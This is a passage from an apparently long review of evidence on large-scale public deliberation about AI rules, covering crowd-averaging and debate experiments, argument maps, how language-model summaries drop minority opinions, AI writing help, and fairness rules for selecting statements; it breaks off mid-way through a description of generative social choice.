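*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested whether preventing people from influencing each other is the best way to deal with shared errors. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people each answered eight numerical questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower in metres, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with a minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

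The average of everyone's first answers, given before discussion, had 52% less error than a typical individual answer. After discussion, the average of the answers agreed on by just four groups of five people had 49% less error than the average of the first answers from all 1,400 people in the 280 groups with complete data.

On the questions that the groups hadn't discussed, averaging the revised answers reduced the error by less than 3%, so the improvement didn't come simply from having a second chance to think. When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 students in a laboratory, the average of four groups again beat the entire original crowd.

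Averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that people share. The groups' agreed answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first answers, so the discussions seem to have removed some of the shared error. The students said they reached agreement mostly by sharing arguments and reasoning together, which they rated 7.7 out of 10 as a description of the process.

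Discussion also made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, so errors from different groups could cancel out. When Navajas and colleagues averaged revised answers from people in different groups, the error was 26% lower than when they averaged the same number of answers from people in the same groups. A thousand people in one online discussion might lose this advantage, because they could all follow the same early mistake.

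The method needs several separate groups, because the answers from only one or two were no better than the average of their members' first answers. Only 280 of more than 900 groups had complete data, and the rest were often incomplete because a member was missing. People who attend a TEDx event and stay for the quiz may also be unusually willing to reason with strangers.

Still, the experiment is encouraging for organisers who worry about overload. The crowd had more than 5,000 people, but each had to listen to only four others. This gives some support to the virtual tables that Tessler and colleagues propose for the Habermas Machine. But Navajas and colleagues could average their groups' numerical answers, whereas the Habermas Machine would have to combine paragraphs, which leaves far more room for mistakes.

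### An argument map compared with a forum

An argument map avoids repetition because each point appears on it only once. Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015) describes a 2012 experiment that compared a map with an ordinary forum by asking supporters of Italy's Democratic Party to debate electoral reform. Researchers randomly divided 640 people into four groups of 160 with similar demographics. Two groups used the forum, and two used a map called the Deliberatorium, where moderators checked that each post made a single point and was in the right place. Over three weeks, 373 people logged in and 194 of them posted.

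The forum produced 290 ideas and the map only 78, but the map had more than twice as many arguments per idea. The researchers had converted the forum discussion into a map before comparing the two, so duplicates probably don't explain much of the difference. The map may have made people examine ideas more thoroughly, or it may have discouraged them from suggesting new ones. The forum may have had more arguments in total, since the map would have needed 3.7 times as many per idea to match it.

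Moderators spent 42 hours on the map and only three on the forum. But organising what people had written in the forum took another 160 hours, so the map took much less work overall for anyone who wanted to use the results. The map's moderators did most of their work in the first week, while people were learning the system. Retention was no worse on the map than on the forum.

*Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate* (Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues, 2018) reports that the forum had more activity and that its users had a better opinion of the collaboration. Map users made fewer self-referential arguments, and viewed and rated more of each other's posts. Klein, Spada and Paulson also describe the map as less intuitive, but report more interactions and a more respectful tone on it. The two accounts seem to conflict on which system was busier, perhaps because one gives more weight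 to writing and the other to reading and rating.

More arguments per idea is a good sign, but it doesn't directly measure judgement. These accounts don't report whether map users knew more about electoral systems by the end, or could state the case against their own proposal. The participants also supported the same party, and people might be less polite when debating opponents. Organisers could try using each tool for what it did best, by collecting ideas in a forum and then moving them to a map for people to examine.

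### What varied opinions add, and what they cost

Varied opinions can bring in considerations that nobody else would have raised. They can also make a discussion harder to follow, and perhaps push people back towards the views of their party or social group. Researchers have studied these effects mostly in separate experiments, so it is hard to say which is largest.

There is a fairly strong case that more people bring new considerations. In *Reason against the machine*, Shortall, Itten and colleagues (2022) review research on large online deliberations and note that many ideas occur to very few people, a pattern they call a "long tail". Suppose one person in 500 would think of a particular objection to a chatbot rule. An assembly of 40 randomly chosen people has an 8% chance of including someone who would raise it, while a consultation with 1,000 people has an 86% chance. After that, most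 newcomers will repeat what somebody has already written, so the number of distinct arguments grows much more slowly than the number of contributions.

AI could supply some of the missing arguments. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a bot did this even when participants knew it was AI. This finding doesn't show that participants reached better conclusions. The arguments a bot adds may also cover a narrow range, since language models tend to express less varied views than people do.

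Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on judgement in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total, on obscure scientific and technological subjects such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read AI-written arguments, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general subject.

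In one version, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words, for at most 600 words in total. The share of participants who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another version, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, and accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

The improvement is real but leaves people not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 92 people, which is too small to rule out that the final result was no better than chance. People also did better on a related question that the AIs hadn't debated (from 50.6% to 58.4%), but Carro and colleagues couldn't distinguish this from chance variation.

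Combining several people's judgements helped more. Weighted voting, in which some votes count for more than others, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. For comparison, the jury theorem predicts 64% for a simple majority of five independent people who are each right 57.6% of the time. The weaker AI models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges mostly didn't benefit from debate, and voting didn't significantly help them either, which is a reason not to let such models weigh the arguments in people's place.

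People can easily follow two opposing arguments, but not hundreds. Shortall and colleagues point out that forums usually sort posts by time instead of topic, so people have trouble connecting them and repeat what others have said. In an experiment described by the Berlin School of Economics, participants whose information was padded with irrelevant words spent longer reading, changed their estimates less and made larger errors than those who received the plain version. The evidence from the simpler version of Enke and Zimmermann's task is consistent with this. But these experiments made the information harder to process without making the opinions more varied, so they don't show how much confusion comes from disagreement itself.

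The evidence that overloaded people fall back on group loyalties is weaker. Enríquez and colleagues base the idea on general research into political reasoning, not on an experiment in which some participants read more contributions than others. Sassine and colleagues did find a small bias towards people's own side. Their estimates imply that when one of eight people posts six times, readers who see the same colours as that person count about 1.2 extra supporters, while readers who see different colours count about 0.7. People seem to notice repetition less when it comes from their own side. However, few people feel loyal to the colour of a dress, so the bias could be quite different in a political debate.

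Carro and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, because many people who began with a mistaken belief gave it up after reading both sides. But their beliefs about supersonic aircraft were probably not part of their identity, so a question about whether chatbots should discuss abortion would be a harder test.

### Judging quality when no answer is correct

Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general knowledge, where researchers can easily check answers and nobody has a reason to vote strategically. Averaging four groups' opinions on whether a chatbot should write a cruel joke doesn't bring anyone closer to the truth in the way that averaging their estimates of the Eiffel Tower's height does. The jury theorem doesn't apply either, because it starts from each person's chance of being right.

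Many questions about AI values have a factual part. For example, large groups may be good at judging whether an AI's unrequested criticism of business plans saves people money. Organisers could ask that separately from the value question of how much those savings should count against a user's wish to be left alone.

The bad effects of overload probably carry over to value questions better than the good effects of averaging do. Someone who miscounts supporters, forgets the best opposing argument or mistakes one source for five has made an error whatever the subject. But averaging away an extreme view might remove either a mistake or the considered opinion of a minority.

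When a question has no correct answer, researchers look at participants' knowledge, the reasons they give, the consistency of their views and how stable those views are over time. Knowledge is the simplest of these to test, but a well-informed person can ignore what they have learned when choosing a policy.

Researchers can study the reasons people give with the Discourse Quality Index, which scores whether speakers justify their claims, show respect and engage with opposing positions. Flechtner warns that the index measures how people talk, not whether they reason together. Groups of language models scored about as well as people on this kind of measure, but their gains in consistent reasoning were small and mainly on less ethically contested questions. A polite, well-argued transcript is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, especially if AI helped to write it.

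Flechtner prefers the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures consistency across a group. Before and after a deliberation, participants rate 20 to 40 statements about the subject and rank several policies. Researchers then calculate how similar each pair of people is in their ratings, and how similar they are in their policy rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1. The index is

1 − 2 × (average difference between the two similarities).

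Suppose Amira, Ben and Chloe get these results on chatbot rules:

| Pair | Similarity of considerations | Similarity of policy rankings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira and Ben | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Amira and Chloe | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ben and Chloe | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The average difference is 0.23, so the index is 0.53. Ben and Chloe lower it because they want similar policies but see the issue in largely different ways. If discussion reduced the difference for that pair to 0.1, the index would rise to 0.80. Amira and Chloe can go on disagreeing without lowering it, as long as they disagree about policy as much as they disagree about the considerations.

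The index suits value questions because nobody has to decide which policy is right. Researchers have tested it on 19 deliberations, and it reliably rose when a deliberation went well. But a group of strict partisans could also score highly, because people who take both their reasons and their policies from the same party will agree on both. It would help to check whether party membership predicts people's answers less well after the discussion than before.

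### Opinions that change from day to day

The teams that received OpenAI's grants for public input on AI often found that opinions changed, "even day-to-day". A company might therefore train a model differently depending on which day it collected the answers. Organisers can measure how stable opinions are by asking the same questions again, which seems easy to do.

OpenAI's account gives no figures for the size of these shifts, and some may not have been changes of mind. If a team asked 100 new people each day and true support stayed at 50%, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 14 points between two days. Even when Park and colleagues asked the same people again within two weeks, about a fifth of the answers changed.

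People may also change their minds for good reasons, such as reading a persuasive objection. The forums on AI showed that opinions can shift during a deliberation. Organisers should worry more about people who change their answers without having learned anything than about those who can explain why they changed them.

OpenAI concludes that a consultation should go deep enough to find values that people rarely change, and be sensitive enough, or repeated often enough, to detect real shifts. Participants seem to accept that rules will need revision. In the project by Konya and colleagues, an average of 85% supported a clause calling for regular policy updates as new issues arise and AI improves.

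Organisers could ask the same people for their opinions again after a day, a month and a year, and compare them with people who hadn't deliberated. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) uses a one-year follow-up to study whether deliberation influences how people vote. But AI changes a lot in a year, so some opinions about chatbots may change because the chatbots themselves have changed.

### How many arguments are useful

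To find out whether a format shows people too many arguments, organisers would have to vary the number while keeping the question and the participants comparable. They could collect 80 distinct arguments about a chatbot rule and randomly assign people to one of four versions:

| Version | Contributions | Distinct arguments | Reading time at 50 words each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 5 | 1 minute |
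| Medium | 20 | 20 | 4 minutes |
| Long and varied | 80 | 80 | 17 minutes |
| Long and repetitive | 80 | 20, each in four wordings | 17 minutes |

The two long versions take the same time to read, so comparing them would show whether the additional distinct arguments help. Comparing the medium version with the repetitive one would show the harm from reading more without learning anything new. Organisers should draw the shorter lists at random for each person, or the results could depend on a few unusually good arguments.

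Afterwards, participants would answer factual questions about the subject, give the best argument against their own view, and estimate how many people held each position. They would also rate considerations and rank policies, so that researchers could calculate the Deliberative Reason Index. To test whether people fall back on party loyalty, the organisers could tell a random half of the participants in each version which rule their own party supports, and see whether this sways them more after a long list than after a short one. A second survey a month later would measure how stable their answers were.

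With about 350 people in each of the four versions, or 1,400 in total, the organisers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share who can state a good opposing argument. The test for loyalties would need several times as many people. The organisers should count people who drop out as not having stated a good opposing argument. Otherwise the long lists might look good only because the people who struggled with them had left.

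The format would have passed its useful limit if people who read 80 varied arguments did worse than people who read 20 on at least one of these measures and better on none. That limit might be 15 arguments for a list sorted by time but 60 for a well-organised map, so organisers would need to test each format separately.

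## Whose views are lost when a language model summarises

If people can weigh only a few dozen arguments, a language model may have to condense the rest. But a 200-word summary of 1,000 opinions has only one word for every five people. Models may mostly leave out people with unusual views, and those people may never learn that others shared their view, because they haven't read the other contributions.

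### Five stages at which a view can disappear

Suppose a company asks 1,000 people how a chatbot should treat someone who is grieving. Most want it to be warm and to mention professional help. Twenty people disagree. They think mourning belongs to the family and the congregation, so the chatbot should offer brief condolences, decline to act as a comforter, and send the person to their own community. Their view could disappear as follows:

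1. Cleaning removes answers that look unusable. Several of the twenty write in a second language, and a classifier discards six of their answers as unclear.
2. Clustering sorts the remaining answers by similarity. Nine of the 14 mention relatives, so the software puts them with 300 people who want the chatbot to suggest sources of support. The other five end up among people who find emotional chatbots creepy.
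3. Merging turns each cluster into one statement. The larger cluster becomes "The chatbot should suggest a therapist, friends or family." The relatives are still there, but the request that the chatbot hold back has gone.
4. Ranking keeps the most popular statements. Even if the view had survived as a separate statement, it would have had 14 supporters against hundreds for each of the others.
5. Wording turns the winning statements into prose. The model writes that people want chatbots to be "supportive and culturally sensitive", and nobody could work out from this what the twenty had asked for.

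Small risks of losing a view add up over five stages. A view with an independent 90% chance of surviving each stage has a 59% chance of surviving all five. At 80% per stage, that chance falls to 33%.

The merging stage can be especially hard to check. Gudiño-Rosero warns that statements designed to bridge disagreements may merge minority concerns into a single collective voice. The text then covers more of what people think but hides the controversy. In the example, someone who checked only whether the summary mentions relatives would conclude that it had covered the twenty.

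### What OpenAI's CoVal kept and dropped

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) applied most of these stages to data from OpenAI's 2025 study and published a long and a short version of the result. Participants had rated six ready-made criteria per prompt, plus any they added themselves, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this).

Language-model classifiers first removed criteria that were unclear, contradictory, too subjective or irrelevant. This left a long version with 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt. For the short version, a language model and human reviewers merged criteria that repeated each other. They then kept up to four non-conflicting criteria per prompt, choosing those with the highest average ratings.

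One prompt came from an imaginary manager who wanted to avoid hiring women as leaders without getting sued. The long version includes one criterion that the chatbot should state a clear moral objection and another that it should stay neutral and not scold the user. The short version omits both, and its four criteria cover legal risks, sexist stereotypes, the business advantages of women leaders, and job adverts aimed at men. A company that read only the short version wouldn't learn that people disagreed about whether the chatbot should moralise, which is probably what it most needs to know.

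The short version did keep some unusual ideas. On whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the long version includes a suggestion that the payment could prevent starvation without covering all living costs, so that people still have a reason to work. The short version includes this idea in a broader criterion about work incentives.

The long version also gives unusual criteria some protection when OpenAI uses it to score replies. Each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If a participant added a criterion, only they rated it, so a rating of 10 gives it a weight of 10. A ready-made criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average has the same weight, because the fourth root of 16 is 2.

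Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among participants, yet it predicted the crowd's preferences about as well as the long one. In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. Scores from the short version put a pair of replies in the same order as the average ranking 76% of the time, compared with 75% for the long version and 50% for guessing.

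### Why a good average can hide a lost minority

The crowd ranking is an average, so the reduced set of criteria could match it even if dropping about three-quarters of the criteria lost some people's views. If 90 people prefer one reply and 10 prefer another, the crowd ranking usually puts the first on top, and criteria that ignored the ten would match it perfectly. Both the full and reduced sets were much worse at predicting individual choices, getting only a little over 60% right.

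The choice of replies also made it hard to detect whether minority views had been lost. A language model had produced the new replies by rewriting the crowd's favourite from the original study, so participants were choosing between variants of a reply most people already liked. Anyone who wanted a very different reply couldn't vote for one. On the original, more varied replies, the long version matched the crowd slightly better than the short one (61% against 58%). The difference is small, but it would be expected if the short version had lost some less common preferences.

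Average ratings have the same weakness. Suppose 90 people in a majority and 10 in a minority rate how well two summaries represent them, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Majority rating | Minority rating | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Summary B | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

Summary B treats the minority far worse, but an organiser who saw only the averages would think the two summaries were equally good. Hitzig and colleagues suggest reporting results separately for subgroups when people disagree. They released the data, so other researchers could check how well each version predicts the choices of people who disagreed with the crowd.

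### The DeliberationBank study

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of loss directly in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* They built a dataset called DeliberationBank from ten questions, such as whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help the country and how AI had changed people's lives. For each question, 300 Americans wrote an opinion, for a total of 3,000.

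Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people, six per summary, first gave their own opinion on the question. They then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

The researchers then wanted to test 18 models on sets of 10 to 300 opinions, with three summaries of each set. Rating every summary from the standpoint of everyone whose opinion went into it would take almost 700,000 judgements, far too many to collect from people. So they trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, on the human ratings. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts how that person would rate the summary.

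On a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted ratings averaged from 0.55 for the weakest model to 0.62 for the best, or roughly 3.4 and 4.0 on the original five-point scale. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the weakest was a tiny model (Qwen3-0.6B), and OpenAI's GPT-5 beat it by only about half a point on the five-point scale, so greater capability doesn't seem to help much.

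Scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models fail to make use of much larger sets. Scores may also level off because most of the main arguments have appeared by the hundredth opinion. Even if the average stays flat, a model could represent common opinions slightly better and rare ones much worse as the set grows.

### Two definitions of a minority

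To find out what happens to minority opinions, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about AI. They asked participants whether they disagreed with most people in the United States, and counted those who said yes as the minority. They also tried defining the minority by how unusual an opinion's content was. For comparison, they measured the gap between randomly chosen groups.

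The table shows how much lower the minority's representativeness scores were than everyone else's:

| Definition of the minority | Gap on the 0–1 scale | Gap on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report, tariffs | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.64 |
| Self-report, AI | About 0.02 | About 0.16 |
| Unusual content, the two questions | 0.03 and 0.04 | 0.24 and 0.32 |
| Random groups | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

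Across all ten questions, the gap was about 0.036 for unusual content, compared with 0.001 for random groups. The minority gaps are modest, but chance probably doesn't explain them.

The two definitions picked out largely different people. This can happen because people have to guess what most of the country thinks. Someone who opposes tariffs because they raise prices may live among supporters and wrongly believe that hardly anyone agrees with them, though their opinion wouldn't count as unusual content. Another person might oppose tariffs because they delay parts for antique clocks, and correctly believe that most people oppose tariffs too. Their opinion would count as unusual content because of the reason they give, even though most people share their conclusion.

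The study found that models represent people less well if they feel out of step with others, and also if they write unusual things. The first finding seems more meaningful for tariffs than for AI, because "How has AI changed your life?" asks about personal experience, and people can't really be outvoted on that. Neither feeling out of step nor writing something unusual shows how many other people would agree with an opinion, so organisers would need votes to find that out.

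The instructions may also have contributed to the gaps, because the researchers asked each model for "an overall summary of the comments" and didn't ask it to include uncommon views. The study therefore shows what models leave out by default. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) found that models summarised opinions more fairly when the prompt framed the task in frequencies, such as 3 people out of 10, and that this worked best with larger models. An organiser could at least ask for a list of views that only a few people expressed.

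### How far to trust the judge

DeliberationJudge's ratings correlate with people's own at only about 0.48, so they account for roughly a quarter of the variation. For the best general-purpose model, the correlation was about 0.20. That comparison slightly favours DeliberationJudge, because the general models received no sample ratings. With five examples, GPT-5 reached 0.42 on representativeness, against 0.50 for DeliberationJudge.

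Random errors by the model that rates the summaries matter less when its ratings are averaged over hundreds of opinions. But the model may systematically underrate how well a summary represents unusual opinions, because few of them appeared in its training data. Part of the measured gap between common and unusual opinions would then come from the ratings and not from the summaries. Asking a few hundred people with unusual views to rate the summaries would test this.

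The judge is also much worse on new subjects. When it was tested on two further questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, its rank correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 for informativeness. A company that wants to use it on opinions about chatbots should therefore collect new human ratings first.

General-purpose models cannot safely be relied on to judge summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges chose the better of two summaries, then chose again with the order swapped. Depending on the judge and the set-up, they picked the summary in the same position both times in 24% to 53% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

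### Whether the order of opinions matters

Zhu and colleagues also contradict themselves on whether the order of opinions affects summaries. Their introduction lists sensitivity to order among the models' biases, but they found no pattern when they tested two models, and their main text reports no meaningful sensitivity. The introduction may be out of date. Enríquez and colleagues, two of whom also worked on DeliberationBank, later cited the study as evidence of sensitivity to order.

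Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, also found an order effect when Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised news articles. Ma gave the model 40 sets of three articles about abortion, one supportive, one neutral and one opposed, in every possible order. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the summaries were closer to whichever article came first. Position explained only 4% to 7% of the variation on that measure, and two other measures showed no reliable effect.

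The evidence from parliamentary debates is stronger. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. They gave another model only the summary, asked it to reconstruct what each speaker had argued, and compared this with the original speech. They also tried summarising in stages, where a model summarised each speech separately, combined all the issues, positions, arguments and proposals, and then wrote the overall summary.

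The curves that Cunningham and colleagues fitted to their results give these scores, where a higher score means that the summary represented the speaker more accurately:

| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in stages | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, one step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
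| GPT-5, in stages | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Claude Sonnet 4's summaries represented a speaker in the middle of the debate far worse than the first speaker. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, left out many of the middle speakers. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change this bias. Summarising in stages reduced it, although the first speakers lost some of their advantage.

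The results from the debates and from DeliberationBank may be compatible. If 200 people make the same point, a model that misses the middle of the list will still pick it up near the beginning, so the average barely changes. Cunningham and colleagues checked each speaker by name, which makes a single omission visible. An opinion that only one or two people hold can be missed in the same way as a speech in the middle of a debate, because it may not be repeated elsewhere.

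Organisers can guard against this with little effort by summarising the opinions several times, shuffling them before each summary. Suppose a model leaves out the middle third of whatever it is given. A view that appears once has a 33% chance of landing there in one shuffle, but only about a 4% chance of landing there in all three of three shuffles. Someone would still have to combine the three summaries without dropping the view.

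The Claude models represented speakers of languages other than English less accurately, even when they worked from the Parliament's official English translations, and shuffling can't fix this. Some of the meaning may have been lost in translation, and the similarity measure may be less reliable for small languages. The models also represented left-of-centre parties better, mainly because they omitted more of what other speakers said, not because they misquoted them. These debates took place in 2005 and 2006, but a worldwide consultation on AI would face the same problem with languages.

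### When AI helps people write their opinions

Contributions may become more alike before anyone summarises them, because many people now write with AI. For *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. A model then wrote its own version of each paragraph from the person's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. The writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

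About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On 22 of 29 attributes, such as how confident or well educated the writer seemed, the AI-assisted paragraphs came across as more alike than the same people's own writing. Writers seemed more confident with AI (by 7.8 points out of 100), more extreme (4.5 points) and less angry (3.7 points). The gain in confidence was much larger for writers who had seemed unusually unconfident (18.3 points) than for those who had already seemed very confident (2.6 points).

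An organiser who read such contributions would get a false picture of the participants. For example, people who are furious about a chatbot's behaviour may sound merely concerned in their AI-assisted comments. But these results are about readers' impressions, and people who sound alike can still make different arguments. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI help did reduce the variety of content. That would be more serious for a consultation, and would resemble the problem with AI representatives, whose opinions tend to be similar even when they represent different people.

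There is a good case for offering the help anyway. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) argues that models can turn personal stories into structured arguments and help marginalised groups put their experiences in terms that decision makers understand. In the example about grief, AI help might have kept the classifier from discarding the six answers as unclear. Organisers could keep the original beside the polished version, so that a summariser or a sceptical reader can check what the person first wrote.

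Röttger and colleagues found that warning writers about the distortions did not make them edit the AI's versions more often or like them less. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration. Training a second model to pick less distorted drafts worked better, but writers were less willing to accept the result. Other kinds of similarity may be easier to reduce. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that AI help made student essays better but more alike in structure, and that a different prompt to the same model could make them more varied.

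### Whether people would summarise more fairly

Defenders of AI summaries can reply that human summaries leave views out too. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) note in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* that human facilitators typically choose which opinions go into a report or on to the next round. A facilitator with 1,000 opinions to read might well skim the last few hundred. People choosing from a randomly ordered list also showed more position bias than most language models did in an experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026).

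This is a fair reply, and DeliberationBank has no evidence against it, because models wrote all of its summaries. A human summariser might have produced a gap of 0.02 on tariffs, or 0.15. In the Habermas Machine study, the AI's revised statements gave minorities more weight than their share of the group, although those groups had at most five members. A better comparison would give the same 100 opinions to experienced facilitators and to several current models, then ask the people who wrote the opinions to rate the summaries without knowing who produced them.

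Even if a language model and human facilitators performed equally well on average, their risks would differ. Different facilitators probably miss different views, so a view that one omits may appear in another's report. If every company used the same model, it could miss the same view each time. However, researchers can test a model on thousands of summaries before anyone relies on it, which they can't do with a facilitator.

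People can also check a model's summary without reading every opinion. Someone who spends about 21 minutes reading 100 of the 1,000 opinions about grief, chosen at random, has an 88% chance of reading at least one of the twenty dissenters. Asking 100 random participants to rate the summary would be less useful if the organisers looked only at the average rating, because the sample would include about two dissenters, whose low ratings would hardly change the average. The organisers should read what the participants who gave the lowest ratings originally wrote.

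## Whether selecting statements by rule protects minorities better than summaries

Organisers can publish a short list of statements, chosen by a stated rule, instead of having a language model condense 1,000 opinions into prose. Either participants or a model can write the statements. People who think the list leaves them out can check whether the organisers followed the rule, which they can't do with a free summary because it has no such rule. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, argue that binding public processes should use only rules that participants can recompute for themselves, even if an opaque system performs slightly better. They point out that nobody defends the secret ballot by saying it measures preferences more accurately.

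Not every rule protects minorities, though. Suppose 51% of participants approve one set of statements and 49% approve another. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) observe in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* that if organisers pick the statements with the most approvals, the list will contain only the first set. Group-aware consensus would let the 49% block the majority's statements but not add their own.

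### Which groups justified representation protects

Justified representation is a fairness rule from the theory of committee elections, applied here to statements instead of candidates. If *n* people take part and the list holds *k* statements, any group of at least *n* ÷ *k* people who all approve the same statement must include someone who approves a statement on the list.

With 1,000 people and 10 statements, the threshold is 100 people. If 100 people approve "Chatbots should leave mourning to families" and none of them approves anything on the list, the list breaks the rule. If only 50 people share that view, organisers can leave them out and still satisfy the rule. To protect a group of 50, or 5% of participants, the list needs at least 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 statements.

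| Smallest group protected | Statements needed | Reading time at 50 words each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of participants | 10 | 2 minutes |
| 5% | 20 | 4 minutes |
| 2% | 50 | 10 minutes |
| 1% | 100 | 21 minutes |

The list doesn't have to grow with the number of participants, since 20 statements protect any group that makes up 5% of a thousand people or of a million. But a group of 49,000 out of a million participants would be just under 5% and have no protection. The twenty people in the earlier example who wanted a chatbot to decline to comfort the bereaved made up 2% of participants, so they would need a list of 50. Few volunteers will read 50 statements carefully, but the company's staff can, so organisers could publish a long list for the people who make the decision and a shorter one for participants.

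*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule for choosing a single statement. Roughly, a group with 5% of participants could veto the 5% of possible statements it likes least. This gives small groups some power however short the text is, but only to block statements. Chooi and colleagues have so far tested the rule on synthetic preferences.

### How one popular statement can satisfy the rule

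Suppose 950 of the 1,000 people approve "The chatbot should be kind to people who are grieving." Once that statement is on the list, at most 50 people have no statement they approve. Violating justified representation would take a group of 100 such people, so the list satisfies it whatever the other nine statements say.

Something similar happens in practice. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied lists of eight comments in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*. Hafid and colleagues report that one or two comments were typically enough to satisfy the rule. Halpern and colleagues removed statements with more than 60% approval from their test data because near-universal statements made even a stronger version of the rule trivial to satisfy.

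*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduced balanced justified representation, which is meant to prevent this. Organisers assign each participant to one statement, with the same number of people per statement, so 1,000 people and 10 statements make ten blocs of 100. The list fails if there is a group of 100 people who all approve the same statement but none of whom approves the one assigned to them. The popular statement about kindness can now be assigned to only 100 people, and the other nine statements have to cover the remaining 900.

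The balanced version also stops a list from overrepresenting a minority. In a standard example that Hafid and colleagues use, two people share one view and a third disagrees. Ordinary justified representation accepts a list with one statement for the pair and two for the dissenter, but the balanced version rejects it.

The balanced rule disadvantages very small groups. Under the ordinary rule, organisers could satisfy the requirement with one or two popular statements and give the remaining places to unusual views, but under the balanced rule they need those places for blocs of 100.

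### Comparing the selection rules

In February 2026, Hafid and colleagues compared several ways of selecting statements, using Americans' answers to six questions about the right to protest. Between 105 and 307 people answered each question on Remesh, which predicted the votes they didn't cast.

One method chose the statements with the most approval. A "bridging" method chose those with the highest approval from whichever political group liked them least, and a "diversity" method tried to cover the whole range of opinion. Other methods approximated ordinary or balanced justified representation. Hafid and colleagues also designed a version of the balanced rule that avoids picking two statements with similar supporters. They counted people as unrepresented if they approved none of the selected statements.

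Two of the six questions were controversial, meaning that five randomly chosen answers left more than 20% of people unrepresented. When the list for these questions had only two or three statements, the new rule usually reduced the unrepresented share the most. Choosing the most approved answers did about as well as choosing at random, or worse. Bridging did better than that, but not as well as the new rule. On somewhat longer lists, the diversity method sometimes beat both the ordinary and the balanced rule.

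The fairness rules didn't seem to reduce agreement, since their lists were about as acceptable across political groups as the most approved answers. The results also held on data from the Habermas Machine study, where people had cast all the votes themselves. However, those groups had only five members, so they had little need for a shortlist.

This study's written definition of balance is stricter than the original and can be impossible to meet. It requires every large group that shares a statement to have at least one member assigned to that statement. If everyone approves the same 11 statements and the list has 10 places, one shared statement will always be missing. This probably doesn't affect the results, because the software uses a simpler step-by-step method.

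The comparison is good evidence against choosing statements by popularity. It can't show whether a list is better than a summary, because Hafid and colleagues deliberately left summaries out.

### Letting a model write the statements

Participants may not have written the statement that would represent them best. In generative social choice, a language model writes candidate statements and predicts how much each person would agree with them. With 100 people and 5 places, the procedure of Fish and colleagues works as follows:

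1. The model looks for a statement that at least 20 people would rate as highly as possible.
2. It predicts everyone's rating of the candidates, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), based on what they wrote and how they rated other statements.
3. The software adds the best candidate to the list, assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, and sets those people aside.
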